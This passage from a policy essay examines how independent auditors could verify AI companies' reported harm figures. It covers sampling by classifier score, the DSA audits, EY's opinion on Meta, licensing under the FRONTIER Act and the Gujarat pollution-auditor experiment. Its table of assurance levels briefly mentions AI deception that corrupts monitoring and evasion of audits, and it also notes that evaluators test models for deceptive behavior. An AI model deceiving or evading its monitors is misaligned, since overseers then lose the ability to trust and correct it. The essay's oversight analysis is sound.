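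A law could set the largest error an auditor may tolerate at a tenth of the reported value. For a reported figure of 0.15%, that would be 0.015 percentage points, or 1,500 in every 10 million conversations.

A percentage threshold alone would miss some important errors. If the true figure rose from 0.145% to 0.155% after a new model came out, and the company reported 0.15% both times, each error would be small but the reports would show no increase. An error only in the data for teenagers might barely change the overall figure. The threshold should therefore also apply to the change since the last quarter and to each age group. Deliberate errors should count as material whatever their size, because a company that falsifies a small number may be falsifying larger ones.

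Auditors also work to different levels of confidence. For limited assurance, they mostly question staff, compare the figures with earlier ones and follow up anything odd. They can then state only that they found no reason to think the figures were materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, they test the records until they have enough evidence to state that the figures are right in all material respects. The European Commission requires reasonable assurance for DSA audits and defines it as a "high but not absolute" level.

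Limited assurance, in which an auditor only looks for oddities, would add little to a harm report. A classifier that misses half the suicidal messages in Spanish could produce the same plausible figure every quarter, so the auditor would probably find nothing odd.

### Finding the cases the classifier missed

Step 5 is the hardest part of the attestation. Suppose the classifier in the example flagged 20,000 conversations, of which 13,500 were real cases. The company estimated that the classifier missed another 1,500, which gives the total of 15,000.

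The auditor can check the figure of 13,500 fairly easily by sampling the flagged conversations. To check the estimate of 1,500 missed cases, it has to find such cases among 9.98 million unflagged conversations.

The obvious method is to read a random sample of these. If a share *p* of the unflagged conversations are missed cases, the chance that a sample of *n* conversations contains none is

(1 − p)^n

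If an auditor reads *n* randomly chosen unflagged conversations and finds no missed case, the auditor can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 conversations, that limit is about 0.1%.

A figure of 0.1% is nearly as large as the reported prevalence of 0.15%. It would allow for almost 10,000 missed cases, so the true prevalence could be as high as 0.23%. On this evidence, the auditor could not sign an opinion with a tolerance of 0.015 percentage points.

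Lowering the bound to 0.01% would require a sample of about 30,000 conversations with no missed cases. If two clinicians each spent five minutes on every conversation, checking this one figure for one quarter would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. The auditor would probably still not get the bound, because a sample of that size should contain four or five missed cases if the company's estimate of 1,500 is right. After finding four, the auditor could say with 95% confidence only that the total was below about 3,000. Separate figures for teenagers or for Spanish speakers would each need their own sample.

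An auditor would do better to sample by classifier score. A classifier typically gives each conversation a score between 0 and 1 and flags those above a cutoff, here 0.5. Most of the cases it misses are likely to score just below the cutoff, so the auditor reads a much larger share of those conversations. To estimate the total number of cases in each score band, the auditor multiplies the number found by the number of conversations that each sampled conversation represents.

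| Classifier score | Conversations | Conversations read | Missed cases found | Estimated missed cases in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 40,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 400,000 | 4,000 | 3 | 300 |
| Below 0.05 | 9,540,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

The auditor has read 9,000 conversations and found 63 missed cases. A simple random sample of the same size would probably have contained one or two. The estimate comes to 1,500, the figure the company reported.

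The auditor found no missed cases in 3,000 conversations from the bottom band, but as before, this rules out only a miss rate above 0.1%, so the band could still contain up to about 9,500 missed cases. Sampling by score works well for finding cases the classifier nearly caught, but does little to find those it can't recognize at all, such as ones involving teenage slang its engineers had never seen.

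For those cases the auditor needs other evidence. It could run a second classifier, built by different people, over the whole bottom band and read the conversations it flags. It could also check the scores given to conversations of users whose families later contacted the company. If these searches found very little, the auditor could reasonably conclude that the first classifier had missed few cases of this kind. The audit opinion should make clear that this conclusion is a professional judgement without a statistical guarantee.

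### EY's opinion on Meta's figures

The closest precedent for attesting a harm metric comes from social media. In August 2020 Meta promised an independent assessment of its content enforcement figures, according to Sarang's post on the company's website, *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*. In May 2022 the accounting firm EY signed an opinion on the figures for the last quarter of 2021.

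In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), EY gave reasonable assurance that Meta had suitable internal controls and that its calculation of the figures was "fairly stated, in all material respects". The figures included the prevalence of bullying and harassment, which Meta estimated at 0.11% to 0.12% of views on Facebook. For rarer content, such as posts about suicide and self-injury, Meta reported only that prevalence was at most 0.05%. AI developers could also report an upper limit when their samples are too small for a proper estimate.

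However, EY gave no opinion on how Meta identified and labeled the content that broke its rules. In the same document, Meta says that at least two people review each sampled item and a third settles disagreements, but EY did not examine that description. If the reviewers had wrongly approved half the hate speech in the sample, the reported prevalence would have been half the true figure, and EY could still have signed the same opinion.

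The opinion was still useful because it made invented figures and bad arithmetic much less likely. But the most serious errors in a harm report will probably be in the labels. If the law only required auditors to attest to the calculation, those errors would go unchecked, so it should also require auditors to re-label the data.

EY also warned that different but acceptable measurement techniques can give materially different results, so a clean opinion doesn't make two companies' figures comparable.

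### Two rounds of DSA audits

Audits under the DSA combine all three jobs. The auditor checks whether a service has complied with its duties, including whether its measures against systemic risks are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The auditor also checks for material errors and omissions in the information the service has to publish. Zornetta (2026) counts the audits among the DSA's most significant innovations, because people had long criticized platforms' transparency reports as unverifiable public relations.

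For each duty the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- positive, if the service complied;
- positive with comments, if it complied but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the company's benchmarks;
- negative, if it did not comply.

An auditor who can't reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance has to explain why. The audit report includes an overall opinion, which is negative if the auditor reaches a negative conclusion on even one duty.

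This rule makes the overall opinion almost useless, because a service that failed one minor duty gets the same negative opinion as one that failed twenty. In the first round, in 2024, every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act audits*. In 2025, 19 of the 21 services with published reports received a negative overall opinion.

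The conclusions on individual duties look much better. KPMG (2026), which audits TikTok, found that the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds, while the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. The services may have improved, or the auditors may have become less strict. A harm report should have a separate audit opinion on each metric, so that one bad figure doesn't obscure the good ones, or the reverse.

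A more serious criticism is that the auditors had no benchmarks for the most important duties. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that, on systemic risks, auditors mostly checked whether a company had documented a process and linked each risk to a countermeasure. For example, the DSA requires a new risk assessment before a service launches a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do an assessment, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had one.

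Auditors also relied on the companies' own definitions. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) uses EY's audit of Facebook as its main example. EY copied its audit criteria from the text of the law and added Meta's definitions where they existed. The law requires services to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Meta defines this as seven or more violations in a year, and the penalty is a 24-hour block. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, so EY could check whether Meta followed its definition but not whether the definition was too lenient.

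FTI Consulting's first-round audit of X showed that a more ambitious audit was possible. The DSA requires terms of service to be in clear and plain language, so FTI ran readability tests on X's terms and published the benchmark it used.

The auditors of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress gave no conclusion on the main systemic risk duties because the Commission was already investigating them. For Facebook, EY skipped 14 provisions, even though it reported that Meta had cooperated fully. The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects that they also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. FTI did reach conclusions on X's risk duties during an investigation, some of them negative.

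Holznagel wants auditors to interpret the law themselves, and accepts that they will sometimes disagree, as lower courts do. That may be right for a broad duty such as reducing risks to public health. For harm metrics, a regulator should write the definitions and the auditors should apply them. The law should also require auditors to give an opinion on every metric even while the regulator is investigating, because the regulator's later decision doesn't change facts such as the number of suicidal conversations.

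The auditor for ChatGPT's first DSA audit will face the same difficulty. The audit period starts in January 2027, when OpenAI's duties begin, and the auditor has to finish the report within a year of that date. Unless the Commission sets benchmarks for chatbots before then, the auditor may have to rely on OpenAI's own.

### How much access each level of assurance needs

An auditor can only test what it has access to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that link the confidence an audit can give to the access it needs. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

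| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Use of several model versions from outside, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Gaps between written policy and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the system's inner workings; samples of training and testing logs; incident records; staff interviews | Problems in areas it didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
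| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

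Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought both might become possible in 2027 with enough investment.

The risks they want auditors to cover include addiction to AI and self-harm, but the access in the table is mainly for testing models and safety practices. A harm metric also depends on what users do. An auditor with AAL-1 access could send a chatbot 1,000 messages from imaginary suicidal users and count the bad replies, but it could not learn how many real users write such messages, so it could not attest to a figure for how common they are.

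AAL-2 with added access to logs of ordinary use would probably be enough for an attestation. An auditor at this level assumes the company isn't actively deceiving it. That is a real weakness, though the test accounts in step 3 would expose some kinds of cheating. A cost of $1 million is 0.2% of the yearly revenue at which the Illinois audit duty begins. AAL-4's hardware checks could detect a secret training run, but they would hardly improve a count of suicidal conversations.

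The access clause in the federal FRONTIER Act is safer to copy than the one in Illinois, because a harm auditor has to run its own searches on the company's databases. In Illinois the auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, and a company could argue that a live database isn't "material". The FRONTIER Act also lists records, personnel and systems.

### Reading conversations without exposing users

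An auditor who samples 9,000 conversations will read some very private messages. Some users would stop confiding in the chatbot if they thought a stranger might read what they wrote.

Most of the audit doesn't require anyone to read conversations. The auditor can run its software inside the company's systems and take away only totals, such as the number of conversations in each score band. People need to read only the samples, and the company can reduce the risk to users in several ways:

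- Software replaces names, addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before a reviewer sees the text.
- Reviewers work in the company's offices or on locked devices that record what they open.
- Only the labels, the totals and a random number for each conversation leave the secure system.

Removing names isn't always enough to protect people's identities. A woman who mentions that she is the only midwife on her island is easy to identify, so reviewers also need a legal duty of secrecy with real penalties. The company could also hide evidence by claiming to remove personal details, so the auditor should compare a small random sample of the edited conversations with the originals.

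Brundage and colleagues point to similar arrangements in company mergers, where a separate team examines confidential files in an isolated "clean room". They want these environments to hide the auditor's tests from the company too, so that it can't prepare its models for them. OpenMined has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to try out software that protects both sides' confidential material during such tests, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

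Security rules can also obstruct an audit. Both the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act let a company restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note, advises developers to start adding such restrictions to their contracts with auditors well before 2028. These rules are reasonable for protecting trade secrets, but an auditor needs to write down labels to re-label a sample, so a reporting law should guarantee the auditor's right to record labels and totals.

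The law should also state that auditors may see personal data where the audit requires it, as the European Commission rules do. The audit clauses in the two American texts don't mention users' personal data, so a company could cite privacy to keep an auditor away from its logs.

If a company erases conversations after 30 days, about two-thirds of the quarter's conversations will be gone before the auditor arrives. The company could set aside a random sample each week, encrypt it with a key that the auditor holds, and delete it once the auditor has signed the opinion. It would have to tell users about this, because some will have pressed "delete" believing that nobody could read the conversation again.

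## Who does the auditing

An auditor checking a figure on suicidal users needs clinicians to re-label conversations and statisticians to estimate how many cases the company missed. An auditor checking a figure on lost jobs needs labor economists. But lawmakers have mostly been looking for experts who can tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon or break into a network, because their laws are about catastrophic risk.

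The table compares five kinds of organization as possible auditors of societal harm.

| Candidate | Relevant skills | Access to company data | Capacity | Penalty for bad work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Tracing figures to records, sampling, testing internal controls | By contract, or by law where an audit is compulsory | Large | Lawsuits, loss of a professional license |
| Specialist AI evaluators | Testing models and getting around their safeguards | Mostly by agreement with the developer | Small | Loss of reputation and clients |
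| Independent verification organizations (IVOs) | Whatever the license requires, so far only catastrophic risk | A legal right under the FRONTIER Act | None yet under the bill | Loss of the license |
| Government institutes | Cybersecurity and weapons, with classified information | Mostly by agreement with the developer | Limited by budgets and pay | Pressure from legislators |
| Academic researchers | Medicine, statistics, economics | What any user can see, plus some data under the DSA from January 2027 | Many people, few of them free for long | Loss of reputation |

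Accounting firms could start soonest, since they already audit large online services under the DSA. They are weakest at checking the labels, which EY left out of its opinion on Meta's figures, but they can hire people to do that. The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires the auditor for its yearly compliance audit to have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting with experts on the safety of frontier models. A law on societal harm could require clinical and statistical expertise in the same way. The firm would still need someone senior who understands the clinicians' work well enough to notice when they do it badly.

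Specialist evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behavior. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes them as a new class of professionals that policymakers increasingly turn to. These evaluators would be good at building a second classifier to search for cases the first one missed, or at finding a type of conversation that is missing from the logs. But they have no special ability to judge whether a reply would push a depressed man closer to suicide.

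Methods for testing models are also immature. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by a digital rights group, warns that it is very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and hard to predict how people will use a system. An auditor of harm figures avoids part of this problem, because the conversations have already taken place and the auditor only has to count them correctly.

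### How an IVO would get and lose its license

The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed American plan for licensing private assessors. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules. An applicant for an IVO license would have to submit a plan that sets out:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it would use to judge a developer's safeguards;
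- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer had made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models change;
- any subcontractors it would use;
- the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.

To grant the license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Adequacy is hard to judge from a written plan, even with help from the expert panels the bill allows. An official who licensed auditors of harm figures could instead test applicants, for example by asking each to label 1,000 conversations that a panel of clinicians had already labeled and comparing the results.

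The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license after finding any of the following:

- the plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a material change compromises its independence from the industry;
- models it verified do not reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
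- it has failed to meet its other duties under the section on verification.

An IVO could keep its license after a model failed if the IVO had identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate correction, and the model failed because the developer did not make that correction.

An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, but it would remain fully responsible for the report. The subcontractors would have to meet the same requirements on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. These subcontracting rules are the part of the bill most worth copying for societal harm. A firm of security engineers could hire psychiatrists from a teaching hospital to re-label conversations, but the firm would still be responsible if the resulting figure was wrong.

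### Strict licenses and weak liability

The threat of revocation gives an IVO a reason to be strict, since approving an unsafe model could end its business. But catastrophic failures are rare and a model's weaknesses may stay hidden for years, which weakens the threat. If a careless IVO had a 2% chance each year that the government would discover it had approved an inadequate model, it would have about an 82% chance of keeping its license for ten years.

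The exception could also encourage IVOs to pad their reports. An IVO that lists 80 weaknesses, with a correction for each, has a defense if any of them later causes trouble, but the developer has to work out which three matter. Platforms behave similarly when they send borderline images to the CyberTipline to avoid a fine. The Under Secretary could refuse to accept padded lists as a defense, and requiring IVOs to rank problems by severity would also help.

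If only two or three IVOs are in business, an official might reasonably hesitate to revoke one's license, because that could leave a developer with nobody to assess it.

Revocation would work better for harm figures, because a regulator can check them often. It could re-label 300 of the auditor's conversations every quarter and compare the results. Within months, the regulator would catch an auditor who missed a third of the dangerous replies, without waiting for a disaster.

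The bill removes most of an IVO's liability for careless work. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims for losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, except for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by its "willful misconduct", a term borrowed from a law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and drugs. The plaintiff would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed its duties under the act and the government's rules could not legally be found to have committed willful misconduct.

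If an IVO carelessly approved a model that later caused 60 deaths and $2 billion in property damage, the victims' families could not sue the IVO for carelessness. The property owners could not sue it even if it had knowingly lied in its report, because the exception doesn't cover property damage. The IVO would probably lose its license for lying, but that would not compensate the owners.

Some protection is sensible because damages from one catastrophe could be far more than an IVO is worth, and few insurers would cover the risk. Without immunity, there might be no applicants. But careless IVOs should still have to pay something, so a cap on damages would be better than near-total immunity. If an audit cost $1 million, for example, the law could limit damages to ten times the fee.

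The bill's immunity covers only catastrophic risk, so it gives auditors no protection when they audit for societal harm. If an IVO also approved a chatbot's self-harm safeguards and a user then died, his parents could sue the IVO under ordinary state law. Their case would be hard to prove, but the possibility of a lawsuit might keep cautious firms away. A cap on liability would suit this work too.

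### Whether there will be enough auditors

Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to do the work. If no applicant qualified, this requirement would never take effect. The compliance audit has no such condition, so large developers would need an auditor about a year after enactment, even if no good auditors were available.

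The bill would have the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out of the market and how independent they are from the AI industry. The first report would be due a year after enactment, about six months after the deadline for the licensing rules, so it might have very little to describe. A count of licensed IVOs also wouldn't show whether any of them could judge a conversation about suicide. Congress would have to add that question to the GAO's list, and it is just as relevant to Virginia's study of IVOs.

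As of September 2026 the bill had not advanced, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. California acted first. On 9 September its governor signed SB 813, which creates a framework for IVOs, and AB 1405, which sets standards for AI auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

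AB 1405 requires a public agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits. These are assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The child safety audits under Adam's Law seem to qualify, but the first are due by January 2029, so unregistered auditors could do nearly all of the first round. An attestation of a harm figure might not be a covered audit, because the auditor checks the figure and only indirectly assesses the controls used to produce it. A reporting law should therefore explicitly require its auditors to register.

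A register can exclude people who break the rules, but it can't create expertise. There are so few experts on frontier AI policy that the same people move between its institutions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing California's frontier law, concludes that the state must strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. By the time it came out, one of its 18 writers and advisers had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California Office of Emergency Services, which could issue emergency orders under a new California bill.

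Far more people have the skills to audit AI's societal harms than to audit whether an AI system can escape its developer's control. A psychiatrist who has spent 20 years assessing suicidal patients can learn to label chatbot conversations in a few days. Training a new expert on loss of control would take much longer.

### Why not have the government do it?

Governments usually use private assessors because they have too much to check themselves. This is why FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, relies on them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology analysis of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, argues that this reason hardly applies to frontier AI, because there are only about five frontier developers. There is also no real pool of qualified private auditors, so government assessors could be faster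 to set up than a private auditing industry. They could also be more independent, since the company under assessment wouldn't be paying them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, and Britain's AI Security Institute already do some of this work, testing frontier models under voluntary arrangements with developers. They can draw on government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that no private firm has.

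Pay is the most practical objection. Khan estimates that a draft federal bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects the main constraint at that level to be the cost of experts whom AI companies also want to hire. Special hiring rules could help the institute recruit faster but wouldn't close the gap in pay. As a partial answer, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests housing the assessors in a body with the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory. The problem is smaller for audits of societal harm, because AI companies aren't trying to hire most of the country's psychiatrists and labor economists.

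Governments can also be slow. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later it was still not settled which incidents they must report. OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release a model if CAISI missed its testing deadline, so the check would weaken when CAISI was busy. Khan would prefer a limited extension, or funding that rises with the number of tests. A late audit of a harm report matters less, because the model is already in use. The regulator could publish the company's figures on time and mark them as unaudited.

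Political pressure worries me less for the tests themselves than for their publication.

An institute answers to the administration in office, which might not want a report published shortly before an election if it shows that chatbots were giving voters wrong polling dates or that AI had eliminated 50,000 jobs. The American record on openness is not encouraging. ARI writes that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models without specifying its criteria, and MLex reports criticism of the administration for keeping the details of its voluntary assessment program private. A law could reduce the risk by fixing the publication date in advance and giving the institute's head a fixed term. Private auditors face less pressure from politicians but more from the companies that hire them.

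The argument from small numbers is also weaker for societal harm. Five developers that each needed two IVO reports a year would need only ten in total. A law based on user numbers might cover 15 companies, and if each reported three mental health figures a quarter, auditors would have 180 figures a year to check. If each figure required labeling 9,000 conversations, and two clinicians each spent five minutes on every conversation, the labeling alone would take 270,000 hours a year, the work of about 150 full-time clinicians. At $100 an hour, it would cost $27 million, more than a quarter of the budget Khan estimates for CAISI. Checking each figure in one randomly chosen quarter a year would reduce the number of clinicians needed to about 38.

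Khan accepts that a hybrid would be reasonable if the volume grew, and ARI describes one in three phases:

1. Government examiners do all the assessments, because there is no healthy market of IVOs yet.
2. An accredited IVO examines each area of risk alongside the government.
3. Two IVOs examine each area, and the government still does a share of all examinations.

IVOs would take on work only in areas where an official had certified, against fixed criteria, that they had enough capacity. ARI would let them check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but the government would always decide whether the framework is good enough. The government would also continue to do some examinations itself, which would maintain its skills and let it check an IVO's results by repeating the work.

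This is a good model for harm reports, although harmful manipulation is the only clearly societal risk on ARI's list. Private auditors could do most of the labeling, while a small government team could relabel a sample and decide what rate of dangerous replies is acceptable.

### Evaluators inside the company

California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. Under the bill, the state would assign outside "embedded evaluators" to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them, and report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

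The bill builds on SB 53 and lowers its computing threshold to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly supports the bill. The Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements if Congress adopted it as written.

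The evaluators would work on catastrophic risk, but the arrangement would also suit harm reports well. A yearly auditor sees the records that a company has kept, whereas an evaluator who is there every week could notice when managers narrowed the definition of suicidal intent, or when a new voice feature launched without logging. The state would need to assign some people with clinical or statistical training, because a security expert might not realize that the new definition mattered. However, evaluators who spend years in one company may come to share its managers' views.

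A companion bill, SB 27, comes closer to a periodic reporting duty. Newsweek reports that it would require developers to publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power between risk mitigation, research and serving customers, subject to independent verification. Those figures would show how much computing power a company devotes to safety, and checking them would require engineers and accountants but no clinicians.

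### What academics could validate

Another proposal would have academics validate chatbots' mental health safeguards. University researchers have much of the expertise that the other candidates lack. Psychiatry researchers know how to test whether a treatment works, and could test a safeguard in a similar way. They could write several hundred conversations based on real patients' experiences, run them on the chatbot with and without the safeguard, and ask clinicians to grade the replies without knowing which ones were produced with the safeguard.

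Such a study would show whether the safeguard worked in those conversations, with that version of the model. It might take a year to design, run and publish, and the company could have replaced the model twice by then. Academics would therefore be poorly suited to signing off a figure every quarter. They also have to teach and apply for grants, and few universities would want legal responsibility for a company's numbers.

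Researchers would be much more useful for work that lasts longer than one model. They could define a dangerous reply, build the labeled set of conversations that every company's classifier has to process, and measure how often experienced clinicians disagree about the labels. An accounting firm could then use that set each quarter, with clinicians on contract. The regulator would have to pay the researchers to add new conversations every year to keep the set useful, because teenagers' slang and the ways people use chatbots change.

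## Keeping auditors independent of the companies they audit

Under the DSA, the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act, a company chooses its own auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. This gives the auditor an incentive to be lenient, even if its fee doesn't depend on its findings.

Suppose a firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year from auditing a chatbot company and expects to keep the client for another ten years. The firm then discovers that the company has reported only half of its chatbot's dangerous replies. If publishing this would raise the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, the firm would lose about $600,000 in expected profit by being honest, even if nobody bribed or threatened it. Other AI companies might also hear that the firm is strict and hire someone else.

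### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and sent the regulator a report.

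The system already had some of the safeguards that people propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

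The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
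- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

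Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. The back-checks found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the full limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors had apparently made up figures that were low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention.

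Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors volunteering for the new system. Changing the incentives was enough to eliminate most of the false reports, at least in Gujarat, although some psychologists argue that auditors who are deeply involved with a client can't remain impartial even if they want to.

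About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings.

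Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those where it was less than one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit faced little risk from an honest audit.

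### Why nobody knows which change worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together and had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show whether random assignment mattered more than back-checks, or whether the central pool mattered at all.

Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began. There was no similar jump under the old system. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest, though something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, presumably because they realized someone might check them there too.

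The changes probably also depended on each other. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no checks can still invent the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. And if a regulator assigns the auditors but lets plants negotiate the fee, the fee may be too low to cover real measurements. A legislature that copied only the cheapest change might therefore achieve very little.

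The results may not fully carry over to AI. Large accounting firms have more to lose than small pollution auditors in Gujarat, so they are less likely to invent figures. They are more likely to settle doubtful cases in the client's favor, for example by deciding that a reply to a suicidal user was clumsy rather than dangerous. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start to collude with auditors.

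Still, the researchers tentatively estimate that the reform's benefits, at $7,300 per plant, exceeded its costs of $1,300, including the cost of cutting pollution. They presented their findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, and in 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors.

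### What the three laws require

The table compares the main safeguards in Article 37 of the DSA, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, with those in the two American texts. The FRONTIER Act has two columns because it sets different rules for compliance auditors and IVOs.

| Safeguard | DSA, Article 37 | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (section 4) | FRONTIER Act, IVO (sections 3 and 5) |
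|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial interests | Yes, as part of a ban on conflicts of interest | Yes | Yes | Left to rulemaking |
| Ban on result-based fees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Left to rulemaking |
| Limits on selling other services | Yes, for related services, from 12 months before the audit to 12 months after | Omitted | Omitted | Left to rulemaking |
| Rotation | After 10 years in a row | Omitted | Omitted | Left to rulemaking |
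| Cooling-off periods for staff | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Left to rulemaking |
| Assignment by a regulator | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Pooled audit fees | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Inspection of auditors | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | In part, through repeat assessments |

A law that leaves auditor independence to rulemaking may require very little. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require the Under Secretary to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding, including reports on where their money comes from and self-audits of their staff and leaders. It doesn't mention rotation, cooling-off periods or other services auditors provide to the companies they audit, so the Under Secretary could satisfy the bill without addressing any of them.

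### Financial interests and fees

The American texts forbid a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. An accounting firm that owned shares in OpenAI, for example, couldn't audit it. But neither text defines "financial interest", and both apply the ban to the auditing firm without mentioning its staff. The firm only has to list its staff's conflicts of interest in the audit report. A lead auditor who owned $500,000 of the developer's shares might be able to sign the opinion if the report disclosed them. A reporting law should forbid this.

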